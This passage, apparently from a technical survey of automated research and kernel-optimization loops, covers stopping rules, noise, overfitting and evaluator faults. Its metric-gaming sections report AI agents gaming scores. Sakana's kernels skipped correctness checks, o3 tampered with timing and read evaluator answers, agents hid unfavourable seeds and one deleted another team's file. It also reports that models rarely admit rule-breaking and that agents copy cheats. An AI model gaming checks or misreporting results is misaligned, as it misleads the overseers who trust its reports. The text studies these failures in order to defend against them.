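Yin and colleagues assume that once the expected gain falls below ε, it stays there. Their full runs on SearchQA and GSM8K fit this assumption, because more than 30 further rounds added little or nothing. *EVIL* (2026), which evolves programs that make predictions from event records and time series, reports a similar case. Extending a run from 100 to 800 iterations produced 21 new best programs on the validation data and a final program of about 400 lines. The validation gains were tiny, and test results did not noticeably improve. A patience rule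 that counted every new best program as progress could have kept this search going for a long time. Requiring a minimum gain would have helped to end it.

Other searches do improve late. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six research agents 100 steps on each of 18 machine-learning tasks. Depending on the agent, an average of 11% to 32% of the final improvement came in the second half of the run. Autoresearch found its best version at step 91 on average. These averages don't show whether the late gains followed a plateau, but halving every budget would have lost some of the improvement.

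In the largest study of waiting times, *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) counted the attempts between one record and the next across 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. The tasks came from nine fields, including data-science contests, superconductors and Formula 1. Records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a gap had already lasted, the longer it was likely to continue. Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which most improvements refine the current best solution, while an occasional attempt starts from scratch.

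In that model, after *Q* attempts without a record, the chance that the next record takes more than *t* × *Q* further attempts is roughly 1/(1 + *t*). After 25 attempts without a record, there is about a 50% chance of waiting more than another 25 and a 25% chance of waiting more than another 75. A plateau therefore ends eventually, but each further attempt is less likely than the last to end it. Unless later records are also larger, the expected gain from one more attempt eventually falls below any fixed cost. Anyone who pays for attempts therefore has a reason to stop at some point, even if breakthroughs are still possible. This reasoning may not fully apply to automated loops, because much of the data comes from contests where new people can bring new ideas, while a loop often relies on one language model throughout.

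A run can also plateau when better scores are still possible on the task. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes ten runs with identical settings and a budget of 512 each, all of which built only on their best program so far. Some improved steadily, while others got stuck early and stayed at a low score for the rest of the budget. Someone who had seen only a stuck run could easily have concluded that no further improvement was possible. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that successful searches tend to make frequent small improvements rather than rare large ones after long plateaus. So a long plateau may be a reason to abandon a run and start another.

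### Changing the search instead of stopping

Many designers respond to a plateau by changing how the system searches. Zou and colleagues tested this after noticing that autoresearch, which follows a single line of changes, had done almost exactly as well as AI Scientist-v2, which explores a tree of alternatives. On average, autoresearch improved by 0.192 of each metric's full range and AI Scientist-v2 by 0.193. All the agents used the same language model and editing tools, so the difference in search method had almost no effect on the average.

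The search strategy did seem to matter on individual tasks. Autoresearch did best where small edits often helped and fell behind where most edits failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built AdaptiveSearch, which begins like autoresearch but switches permanently to developing several of its best earlier versions side by side if a set number of steps pass without improvement. Its average improvement was 0.208, and it ranked in the top two both on tasks where improvements were common and on tasks where they were rare. However, its lead is small, and the researchers designed it after seeing how the other agents had done on the same 18 tasks.

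*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the ideas it tries when the best score has not improved for a set number of generations. If all the strong programs use the same optimization method, we can't tell from their scores whether another method would be better. ExpEvolve therefore uses a language model to identify what the top programs have in common. It then tells the model that writes new programs to avoid those features, and it makes more of its attempts at random.

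On 11 mathematical problems, with 200 programs per run, ExpEvolve usually beat the simpler search it extends. Its average result was better on ten problems and equal on one in runs of 20 generations, and better on eight and equal on three in runs of 10. Each average covers only three runs. ExpEvolve also uses the ideas it has identified to guide the search between plateaus, so these comparisons don't show how much its response to plateaus contributed.

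Other systems adjust different parts of the loop. When progress stalls, *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks the language model for more candidates at once. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a second agent can revise the search procedure, and runs on a code-speed task show further jumps after plateaus.

AdaptiveSearch and ExpEvolve still ran to a fixed budget in these tests. A plateau changed how they used their remaining attempts but did not end the run early. Stopping and switching methods can also be combined, because Yin and colleagues' alarm measures the proposals from one search method, and a new method may produce better ones. A first alarm could trigger a change of method, and a second could end the run.

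## Checking that a higher score is a real improvement

A run usually ends with a candidate that scores higher than the starting program, but the candidate may be no better. The higher score may come from a lucky measurement, overfitting to the evaluator's data, or a fault in the evaluator that the candidate exploits. Repeating the measurement shows whether the score was luck, and testing on new data reveals overfitting. A candidate that exploits a fault can pass both checks, so someone also has to look at how it gets its score.

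### Selection from noise

Repeated training runs differ because they use different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and a program's running time varies with what else the machine is doing.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and the evaluator measures each one once. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5σ better than the starting program. This false gain grows slowly with the number of changes tried, from about 1.5σ for 10 changes to 3.2σ for 1,000 and 3.9σ for 10,000.

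Real improvements look larger than they are for the same reason. Suppose the true effects of the changes also follow a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation τ. The expected true gain of a candidate is then

true gain = observed gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is half of σ, only a fifth of any observed gain is real. The best of 100 changes will look about 2.8σ better, but the real improvement will be about 0.56σ.

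Averaging repeated measurements divides the random error by the square root of their number. Measuring all 100 changes four times each would halve the illusory gain to 1.25σ, but would take 300 extra measurements. Measuring everything once and then retesting the ten best candidates ten times each takes only 100 extra. The new averages have to leave out the original scores, because the candidates were chosen partly for lucky results in that first round. Picking the best of the ten retested candidates brings back an illusory gain of up to about 0.5σ, so the final choice needs one more fresh evaluation before anyone reports its score.

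The evaluator should run these repeats, not the agent. Akhbari lists the ways agents gamed the score in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, one of which was to privately run a method with many seeds and share only the best result.

Autoresearch trains the model once for each change, so luck probably explains some of the changes it keeps. If no change had any effect, the first experiment would beat the starting program with probability 1/2, the second would set a new record with probability 1/3, and so on. These probabilities add up to about 4 kept changes in 83 experiments and about 6 in 700. Karpathy's agent kept 15 of 83 in one run and about 20 of 700 in another, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the results. Karpathy later tested these changes on a larger model, and it also trained faster. That test is better evidence because it was a new measurement.

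### Overfitting to the validation data

A search that uses the same validation data hundreds of times can find candidates that suit only those examples. Running more seeds will not reveal this, because the candidates do score well on the validation data. The way to check is to test them on data the search never used.

Researchers at Meta measured the problem on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle contests, by comparing two ways of choosing the final solution from those an agent had produced. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. For agents that used tree search or evolutionary search, changing only this final choice helped as much as using test scores throughout the run, which means that these agents had found better solutions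 but failed to choose them.

No real system can choose by test score, because the test data would then no longer be held out. The highest of many test scores is also partly due to luck, so a real system could not gain all of the 9 to 13 points.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then asked whether this was really overfitting. In many earlier systems, the agent split the data, scored its own candidates and reported the result. An easy split or a bug in the agent's scoring code could produce a high score that no fairly scored candidate would beat. Their system, AIRA2, splits the data once, before the search. The agents train on 80% of it. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10%, and the agents see the score but not the correct answers. The remaining 10% is used to choose the final solution.

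They tested AIRA2 with and without this arrangement on 30 contests. The figures give the average percentile among human entrants, so higher is better.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Two more days of search achieved nothing with self-reported scores, but results kept improving with the fixed evaluation. Choosing the final solution on the untouched 10% of the data, rather than on the data that had guided the search, also made little difference. If the search had overfitted, using the untouched data should have worked clearly better. The researchers conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused most of the decline in earlier systems, though they expect that overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power. The experiment changed several things at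 once, so it doesn't show whether the fixed division, the hidden answers or the separate scoring program helped most.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reached a similar result on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. Claude agents tried up to several hundred versions of a model and saw only their validation scores. Results on held-out data rose along with the validation scores on all eight datasets.

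The researchers also tried telling the agent even less. After each attempt, it learned only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. The agents did at least as well on held-out data as those that saw exact scores. This restriction also makes it possible to calculate how far the search can overfit. If the answers could have led the agent to at most *N* different models, then with probability 1 − δ the validation accuracy of every one of them is within

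√( ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*) )

of its true accuracy, where *n* is the number of validation examples. An agent that makes 50 attempts and stops at its seventh record could have received about 14 million different sequences of answers. That sounds like a lot of room for overfitting, but *N* appears inside a logarithm. With 5,000 validation examples, the possible error is 4.7 percentage points for the seventh record, compared with 2.4 for the first. The actual differences were between 0 and 1.9 points on the five datasets to which the researchers applied the bound.

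The number of examples matters much more. Under the formula, a score on the 24 validation tasks in Yin and colleagues' OfficeQA experiment could be off by up to 28 points at 95% confidence, even for a single model chosen in advance. Bertran and colleagues got their good results on validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, and those results may not carry over to sets this small.

Agents do overfit when the setup encourages it. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs." For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels that an agent could memorize to raise its validation score. In 38 of 102 cases where the agent set a new record, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Often the agent had trained its model on the validation examples.

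One test for overfitting needs no further data. The researchers had a language model summarize the winning method in at most 128 tokens, then gave the summary and the training data to a new agent. An expert can rebuild a good method from a few words about the type of model and how to train it, but memorized answers don't fit in so short a summary. The new agent failed to match the original result in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64. This overfitting was deliberate and severe, so the test may miss milder cases.

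### What EvoTrace shows about rising scores

A real increase in score can also mean less than it seems to. Pelleriti and colleagues published their 121 recorded runs as a dataset called EvoTrace, which shows what kinds of changes raised the scores. It contains 10,672 programs that four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) wrote for 6 mathematical tasks and 10 programming-contest problems.

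The researchers used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels matched a researcher's exactly about three-quarters of the time. The most common type was tuning, which changes the numbers in a program but leaves the method alone. The edits most likely to raise the score were of other types:

- Edits that added or removed an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score. There were only 104 of them, and this was the one type that the language model did not label reliably.
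- Edits that made the same calculation run faster had 1.6 times the odds.
- Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm with a different approach had 1.55 times the odds. These come closest to new ideas, and they made up about a tenth of all edits.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much tuning could achieve alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and used Bayesian optimization to adjust up to eight numbers in each, leaving the methods unchanged. With only 24 evaluations per program, this improved 22 of the 36. They also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score from the run each came from, and 13 matched or beat it. In one geometry problem, the full run reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

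On these mathematical tasks, an older, cheaper method could have done much of the work of the later search, though the language model still had to write a program worth tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend publishing the tuned score of a single program next to the final score of a run, so readers can see how much of the gain needed a new method.

Recombination is harder to measure. Edits that added a new component alongside the existing ones were about 1.2 times as common among the ancestors of the final programs as among all edits. It is unclear from the traces whether the language model invented such a component or remembered it from its training. The traces also show a lot of repetition. In 118 of the 121 runs, the share of added lines that restored previously deleted code grew over the course of the run. One search deleted a setting for an optimization routine, restored it, deleted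 it again and restored it again within about 14 iterations.

The researchers also reran the exact prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. Almost all the replies ran, but almost none were the same program, and their typical score was 76% of the original. A record is the best of many attempts, so another attempt from the same prompt will usually score lower. This doesn't change the original program's score, but repeating the whole run will probably produce a different program, possibly with a lower score.

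The contest problems test overfitting directly because the organizers judge programs on private test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on these cases. The private result improved along with the public score in 9 combinations, got worse while the public score rose in another 9, and did not change in the remaining 12. Most of the losses were small, but three were severe, at 489, 1,610 and 1,995 rating points. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but on the private cases OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

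### Metric gaming

Re-evaluating a candidate isn't enough on its own to show that a higher score is a real improvement. A candidate that exploits the evaluator can get the same high score with any seed, and even on new data if the same faulty program does the scoring.

The best-known example in automated research is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels. In February 2025 the company announced that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Other programmers soon tried them, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a fault in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel could pass with a correct answer already in memory, without calculating anything. The company apologized, repaired the evaluator and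 revised its claims.

Later that year METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed the score in about 30% of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. In some runs it tampered with the timing of a program, and in others it retrieved the evaluator's own answer. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR suggested that the difference might be partly because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. Akhbari cites a METR collection of 103 cases in which models ignored or got around a task's limits without being prompted to. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's more recent work with four AI companies, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

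Some exploits also pass held-out tests. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, agents noticed that the most frequent answer in a mathematics dataset was often the right one. Akhbari points out that the held-out questions had the same pattern, so the shortcut worked there too. The same could have happened with the "A" answers in the LiveMath run. To discover that the model had not learned any mathematics, someone would have to test it on questions from a different source or read the method.

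Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's figures with others reported by Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

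| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate matters in a long search. If each candidate had an independent 0.8% chance of containing an exploit, a run of 100 candidates would have a 55% chance of producing at least one, and a run of 1,000 would produce about eight. The search would favour those candidates if the exploit gave them high scores. These figures are only an illustration, because the rate in a particular research loop could be much higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios. But they show why the winning candidate still needs to be checked when the search uses a model that rarely produces exploits.

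Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on cybersecurity tests of five leading models by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). All five broke the rules at some point, and when asked about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI found the cases by having a language model read the full record of each run. It treats its counts as lower limits because this monitor can miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar tool and had people confirm every case it reported.

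Exploits can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Among those that saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem (70%) than agents that had seen an empty record (32%).

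Vaid studied teams that share their work, but most research loops also show earlier candidates to the language model. If the same effect occurs there, giving an exploit a failure score is not enough to contain it. The user should also remove the candidate, and any later candidates that copied the trick, from the database and keep them out of future prompts.

### When more search makes the result worse

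Noise makes a candidate look better than it is, but under the bell-curve assumptions above, a longer search still finds better candidates on average. For the true quality to fall, the search has to find bad candidates that score well. The standard demonstration comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied what happens when a language model is trained to score well on a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as the "gold" standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimized a language model's answers against these proxies.

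The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

*d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and it grows with *n*. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the answers are worse than with no selection once *d* passes twice that value. Larger proxies trained on more data allowed more optimization before the gold score declined. The experiments used text answers and one program in place of human judgment, so the formula doesn't directly apply to research agents.

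The same rise and fall can happen in a research loop. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug that gives it the highest score, although its true quality is −1. The evaluator measures the true quality of the other candidates perfectly, and that quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner exploits the bug | Average true quality of the winner | Average after repairing the bug |
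|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | −1.0 | 3.9 |

The winner's score rises in every row, so someone who sees only the scores will not notice the decline.

Akhbari points out that dividing the same number of candidates among more generations doesn't necessarily help, because the total number the search ranks is what matters.

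In recent tests on research agents, stronger optimization led to this decline when the agents could influence the score or see the answers. AIRA2's results with self-reported scores peaked early and then slipped. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments with open validation data, held-out results stalled or fell while validation results improved. With hidden data and an outside scorer, neither group saw a decline, in up to 72 hours of search in one case and several hundred iterations in the other.

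### Stopping earlier or repairing the evaluator

In the example, it is best to stop after about 100 candidates, when average quality is 2.2. Repairing the bug raises average quality to 2.5 for the same number of candidates and lets it reach 3.9 if the search continues. AIRA2 shows a similar pattern. With self-reported scores, stopping after 24 hours instead of 72 would have gained half a percentile point, well within the margin of error. The fixed evaluation gained 15 points at 24 hours and almost 20 at 72.

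Stopping early also requires knowing when the true quality has peaked, which the score doesn't show. A researcher with a trustworthy second measure can find the peak. But most systems keep their earlier candidates, so the researcher could also let the run finish and use the second measure to choose among them. Stopping early would then save computing time without improving the final choice.

Early stopping is more useful against faults that nobody knows about. A user can't fix an unknown bug, and each further candidate might exploit it. In the LiveMath run, for example, Yin and colleagues' alarm came before the trick appeared. Setting a target helps in the same way. If a program that takes 48 milliseconds is fast enough, the user has little reason to keep searching for one that takes 5 milliseconds and may do no work.

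An evaluator may also be impossible to repair because better data doesn't exist or costs too much. With 24 validation tasks, a short search followed by a careful test may be the best option. When repair is possible, the evidence favours repairing the evaluator before deciding how long to search. Akhbari mentions combining repair and search by looking for exploits during the run and strengthening the evaluator each time one turns up.

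### A procedure for checking the winner

These checks work best when the ones that need the fewest resources come first, so that only the few candidates that pass them go on to the rest. Before the run begins, the user should set aside the hidden data and decide what counts as passing.

1. Run the correctness gate again in a clean environment. Use new inputs, including unusual sizes and extreme values, and start with empty memory so that no earlier answers are available. The evaluator's code and the correct answers should be where the candidate can't read or change them. It also helps to submit a program that does nothing, because an evaluator that passes it has a fault.

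2. Test the few best candidates on hidden data. Include the starting program, since a gain only means something in comparison with it. Every result that goes back to the agent makes the data less hidden, so the agent should see none of them, or at most whether a candidate passed. If possible, take some of the data from a different source, in case the original dataset contains a shortcut.

3. Measure the chosen candidate and the starting program again with new seeds, on the same machine and in alternating order. Leave out the scores from the search. With a standard deviation of σ for each measurement and *r* measurements of each program, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*r*). If σ is 1% and the expected gain is 1%, four measurements of each program give a standard error of about 0.7%, too large to confirm the gain. With 16 of each, the standard error is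 about 0.35%.

4. Read the winning code and find out where the gain comes from. Remove one change at a time and measure again, then tune the numbers in an earlier version to see whether that achieves as much. A sudden jump in the score deserves particular attention, as does a running time that seems too short for the work involved. A language model can help to read the code, preferably a different one from the model that wrote it. Giving a short description of the method to a new agent tests whether the method works without the details of the original program.

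5. Try the candidate in real use on a small scale, with the old version still available. Measure what people wanted in the first place, such as the time that a whole service takes to respond, instead of the time for one operation. A kernel that runs twice as fast saves only 1% of the total time if it accounted for 2% of it. The user can then compare the result with what the application needs and decide whether to run the search again.

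## Optimizing kernels and training speed

A kernel is a program that runs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A language model calls the same few kernels over and over, so a small time saving in one of them adds up. Kernels suit automated search because a system can check a new kernel's output against that of an existing, slower version and score the kernel by its running time. Running time is also close to what the user wants to reduce, as long as the test inputs and the machine resemble those in real use.

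For timing a program, Google Cloud recommends a few warm-up runs and then the best of several timings. Other work on a machine can slow a program down but can't speed it up, so the fastest run is usually closest to the program's own speed. *Warpline* (2026) describes a kernel optimizer that times the old and new versions in the order old, new, new, old, which cancels out a steady drift in the machine's speed. The optimizer accepts the new version only if it is faster by more than half the spread of the old version's timings. If those range from 98 to 102 microseconds around a median of 100, the new version has to be more than 2% faster.

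### AlphaEvolve's faster kernels

Google used AlphaEvolve to optimize a matrix-multiplication kernel that helps train Gemini, its family of language models. The kernel divides a large multiplication into tiles, smaller blocks that the chip can handle efficiently. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. Engineers had either searched for a good size for every new shape or written a rule by hand that picks a size for any shape. Google instead had AlphaEvolve evolve such a rule. Changing the rule changes how the kernel divides the work but not the arithmetic, so the search could optimize for running time without making the results incorrect.

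Novikov and colleagues collected real input shapes from the kernel's users. The search tried to reduce the running time on half of these shapes, and the researchers kept the other half to test the rule on shapes the search had not used. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google put the rule into use. Optimizing the kernel took days of automated experiments, compared with several months of engineering work before. The researchers give one average instead of a figure for each half, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, was specific to the shapes used in the search.

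In the second case, AlphaEvolve optimized FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. It edited low-level code that a compiler had already generated and optimized. A bad edit here could break the calculation, so the evaluator compared every candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

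### How much a faster kernel can save

The two figures for the first kernel show roughly how much of Gemini's training time it took up. If a kernel accounts for a share *p* of the training time, then

time saved in training = *p* × time saved in the kernel

where both savings are fractions of the original time. The result depends on what "23% faster" means:

| Meaning of the 23% | Time saved in the kernel | Kernel's share of training time | Still left to save |
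|---|---|---|---|
| Running time divided by 1.23 | 18.7% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| 23% less running time | 23% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Even an infinitely fast kernel would save at most 4% to 5% of the training time, including the 1% AlphaEvolve has already saved. Doubling the kernel's current speed would save about another 2%, the next doubling about 1%, and the one after that about half a percent. The 1% is a rounded figure, so the true saving could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the maximum could be as low as 2% or as high as 8%. AlphaEvolve was instructed to minimize the kernel's running time, and that score doesn't measure the rest of the training run.

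Even a small percentage saving can be a lot of compute. For a training run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, a 1% saving is 10,000 chip-days. But someone deciding whether to continue the search should compare the resources it would use with the most it could still save.

A system could also move on to another kernel. Suppose one kernel takes 40% of the running time and another takes 5%. Cutting the first kernel's time by an eighth saves as much as eliminating the second. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a system that applies this reasoning by measuring a whole model, ranking its kernels by their share of the running time and working on the highest-ranked ones. After each test, a controlling program keeps the change, reverts it or moves to the next kernel. The benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) also weights each kernel's result by its importance.

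### The roofline

The shortest possible running time is unknown for most programs, but for a kernel the chip's specifications set a lower limit. The usual way to estimate it is the roofline model. A kernel has to do a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain amount of data between the processor and its memory. The chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

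shortest time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's B300 chip can do 75 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and move 7.7 trillion bytes per second. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 trillion operations, or 27 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result takes only 0.16 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the minimum run time and the kernel is compute-bound. Adding the same matrices moves just as much data but takes only 100 million operations, which the chip can do in a few microseconds. Moving the data then sets the minimum run time, 0.16 milliseconds, and the kernel is memory-bound.

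Knowing which resource limits a kernel helps an agent decide what to optimize, since faster arithmetic can't speed up a memory-bound kernel. *cuPilot* (2025) describes a system that puts this information in the language model's prompt so that the model concentrates on the limiting resource.

### Stopping near the limit

At NVIDIA, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, turned the hardware limit into a stopping rule. They call the limit the speed of light. Their agents had 40 attempts at each of 59 problems from KernelBench, a standard collection of kernel tasks. Under the rule, work on a problem ends when the best kernel is faster than the version in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and

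best time ≤ (1 + ε) × shortest possible time

With ε at 25% and a limit of 1 millisecond, the agent stops once it has a kernel that runs in 1.25 milliseconds. The researchers combined this with a plateau rule, which also applies only if the kernel already beats PyTorch.

They tested the rules by replaying the records of finished runs and calculating what each rule would have saved. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, the strongest model they used.

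| Work on a problem ends when the best kernel | Tokens saved | Average speed-up kept |
|---|---|---|
| is within 25% of the limit | 15% | 99.6% |
| is within 100% of the limit | 20% | 97% |
| is within 300% of the limit | 42% | 90% |
| is within 100% of the limit, or has not improved in 16 attempts | 36% | 94% |
| is within 100% of the limit, or has not improved in 4 attempts | 61% | 85% |

Across nine combinations of models and agent designs, the best settings saved 19% to 43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the speed-up. Hari and colleagues picked those settings after seeing the results, and the settings differed between combinations, so a user choosing them in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

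The hardware limit adds something that a plateau rule lacks. Two kernels may both have gone ten attempts without improving, but if one takes 1.1 times the shortest possible time and the other takes 10 times, only the second has much left to gain. The same ratio, *g*, helps the agent to choose among ideas. Hari and colleagues rank each idea by

*S*^(1 + max(0, log₁₀(*g*/5))) / risk

where *S* is the speed-up the language model expects, and the risk combines the chance of a failed implementation with the chance of a disappointing result. When *g* is 5 or less, the exponent is 1, so a fourfold speed-up counts for twice as much as a twofold one. When *g* is 50, the exponent is 2 and it counts for four times as much. An agent that is far from the limit therefore takes on more ambitious ideas.

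A kernel that runs faster than the limit may be skipping some of the work, so the researchers flagged any kernel that exceeded the limit by more than 10%. This check flagged few kernels, because most of those that gamed the evaluator were not fast enough to trigger it. A language model caught many more by comparing the code with a list of the work the kernel was supposed to do. With one agent design, this review reduced GPT-5.2's average speed-up from 5.34 to 2.85. A similar review of the public kernels from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, the system with the faulty evaluator, left an average speed-up of only 1.13.

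### Agents that beat the calculated limit

The roofline gives a speed limit for one algorithm and one number format. An agent that changes either can write a program that runs faster than the limit without cheating. Zhang and colleagues had 28 language models rewrite 30 standard numerical programs for the B300, set no budget, and let the models decide when to stop. Among the programs that passed the tests, Gemini 4 Neon's ran on average at 2.0 times the roofline limit, and Claude Opus 5.5's at 1.6 times. Programs from Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, averaged 0.32 times the limit.

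In 103 cases, a model beat the limit while keeping the original algorithm. In 66 of these, it moved work to parts of the chip that are much faster but handle numbers with fewer bits, and it met the accuracy requirement. In the other 37, it kept data on the chip through several steps of a simulation, so it moved less data than was assumed in calculating the limit.

Another 15 solutions beat the limit with a different algorithm. One of the programs updates a line of numbers 662 times, each time replacing every number with an average of itself and its neighbours. Gemini 4 Neon found a way to do all 662 updates in one calculation, and its solution ran at 201 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a real improvement but point out that their test checks only the final numbers. Many scientific applications also need the intermediate numbers, so the method would help them less.

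A rule that stopped every search at the roofline would have missed some of the best results, and the 10% check would have flagged the largest gains as suspicious. Hari and colleagues avoided part of this problem by calculating their limit for a shorter number format. The limit can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models work out the limits together, and human reviewers corrected 9 of the 30. The corrections changed the limit by a factor of 1.7 to 26 for the six programs that simulate a process step by step, and by at most 5.5% for the rest.

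The agents rarely used such limits to decide when to stop. A language model read the records of all 840 sessions and judged only six of the stops justified, five of which were made by Claude Opus 5.5. The four large Claude models tended to continue after they had stopped making progress, while Gemini 4 Neon and most of OpenAI's models usually stopped without a reason. The large Claude models estimated performance numerically in almost every session, but they apparently used these estimates to find improvements and seldom to decide that a kernel was fast enough.

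### A week on one attention kernel

Attention kernels are among the most heavily optimized programs in AI, so they show what automated search can add when experts have already found most of the gains. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), another NVIDIA team let a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on an attention kernel for seven days without human help. The agent decided which earlier versions to study, what documentation to read and when to run a test. The score was the kernel's speed, and the kernel had to pass a correctness check.

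The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Experts had spent months optimizing both for this generation of chips. In some tests with shorter texts, the differences were within measurement noise. At the team's request, the agent later adapted the kernel to a related form of attention in about 30 minutes.

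The run had a time budget but no target speed. If the agent stalled or kept making edits that didn't help, a supervising process reviewed the history and suggested new directions. Speed improved in jumps separated by plateaus, and the five largest jumps came at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33. The researchers measured the last three on the kind of attention in which every part of a text can refer to every other part. Speed rose by 8.1% at version 20, 1.1% at version 30 and 2.1% at version 33. If the run had stopped at the plateau after version 20, the result would have been a few percent slower, a difference about as large as the final lead over cuDNN.

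The kernel reached 1,668 trillion operations per second. Zhang and colleagues give a peak of 2,250 trillion for the B300 chip in this number format. If the B200 used here has the same peak, the kernel ran at 74% of it, and further optimization could make it at most about 1.35 times as fast without changing the algorithm or number format.

The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that wrote new attention kernels for two generations of NVIDIA chips. On the newer generation, its kernel was faster than FlashAttention-4 in 98 of 124 tests, but faster than the best available alternative in only 63. The average lead over the best alternative was 7% on the newer generation and 10% on the older one.

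### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The model has to get its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, down to 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. This target comes from a model that Andrej Karpathy trained in 2024 to match the smallest version of GPT-2, according to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*.

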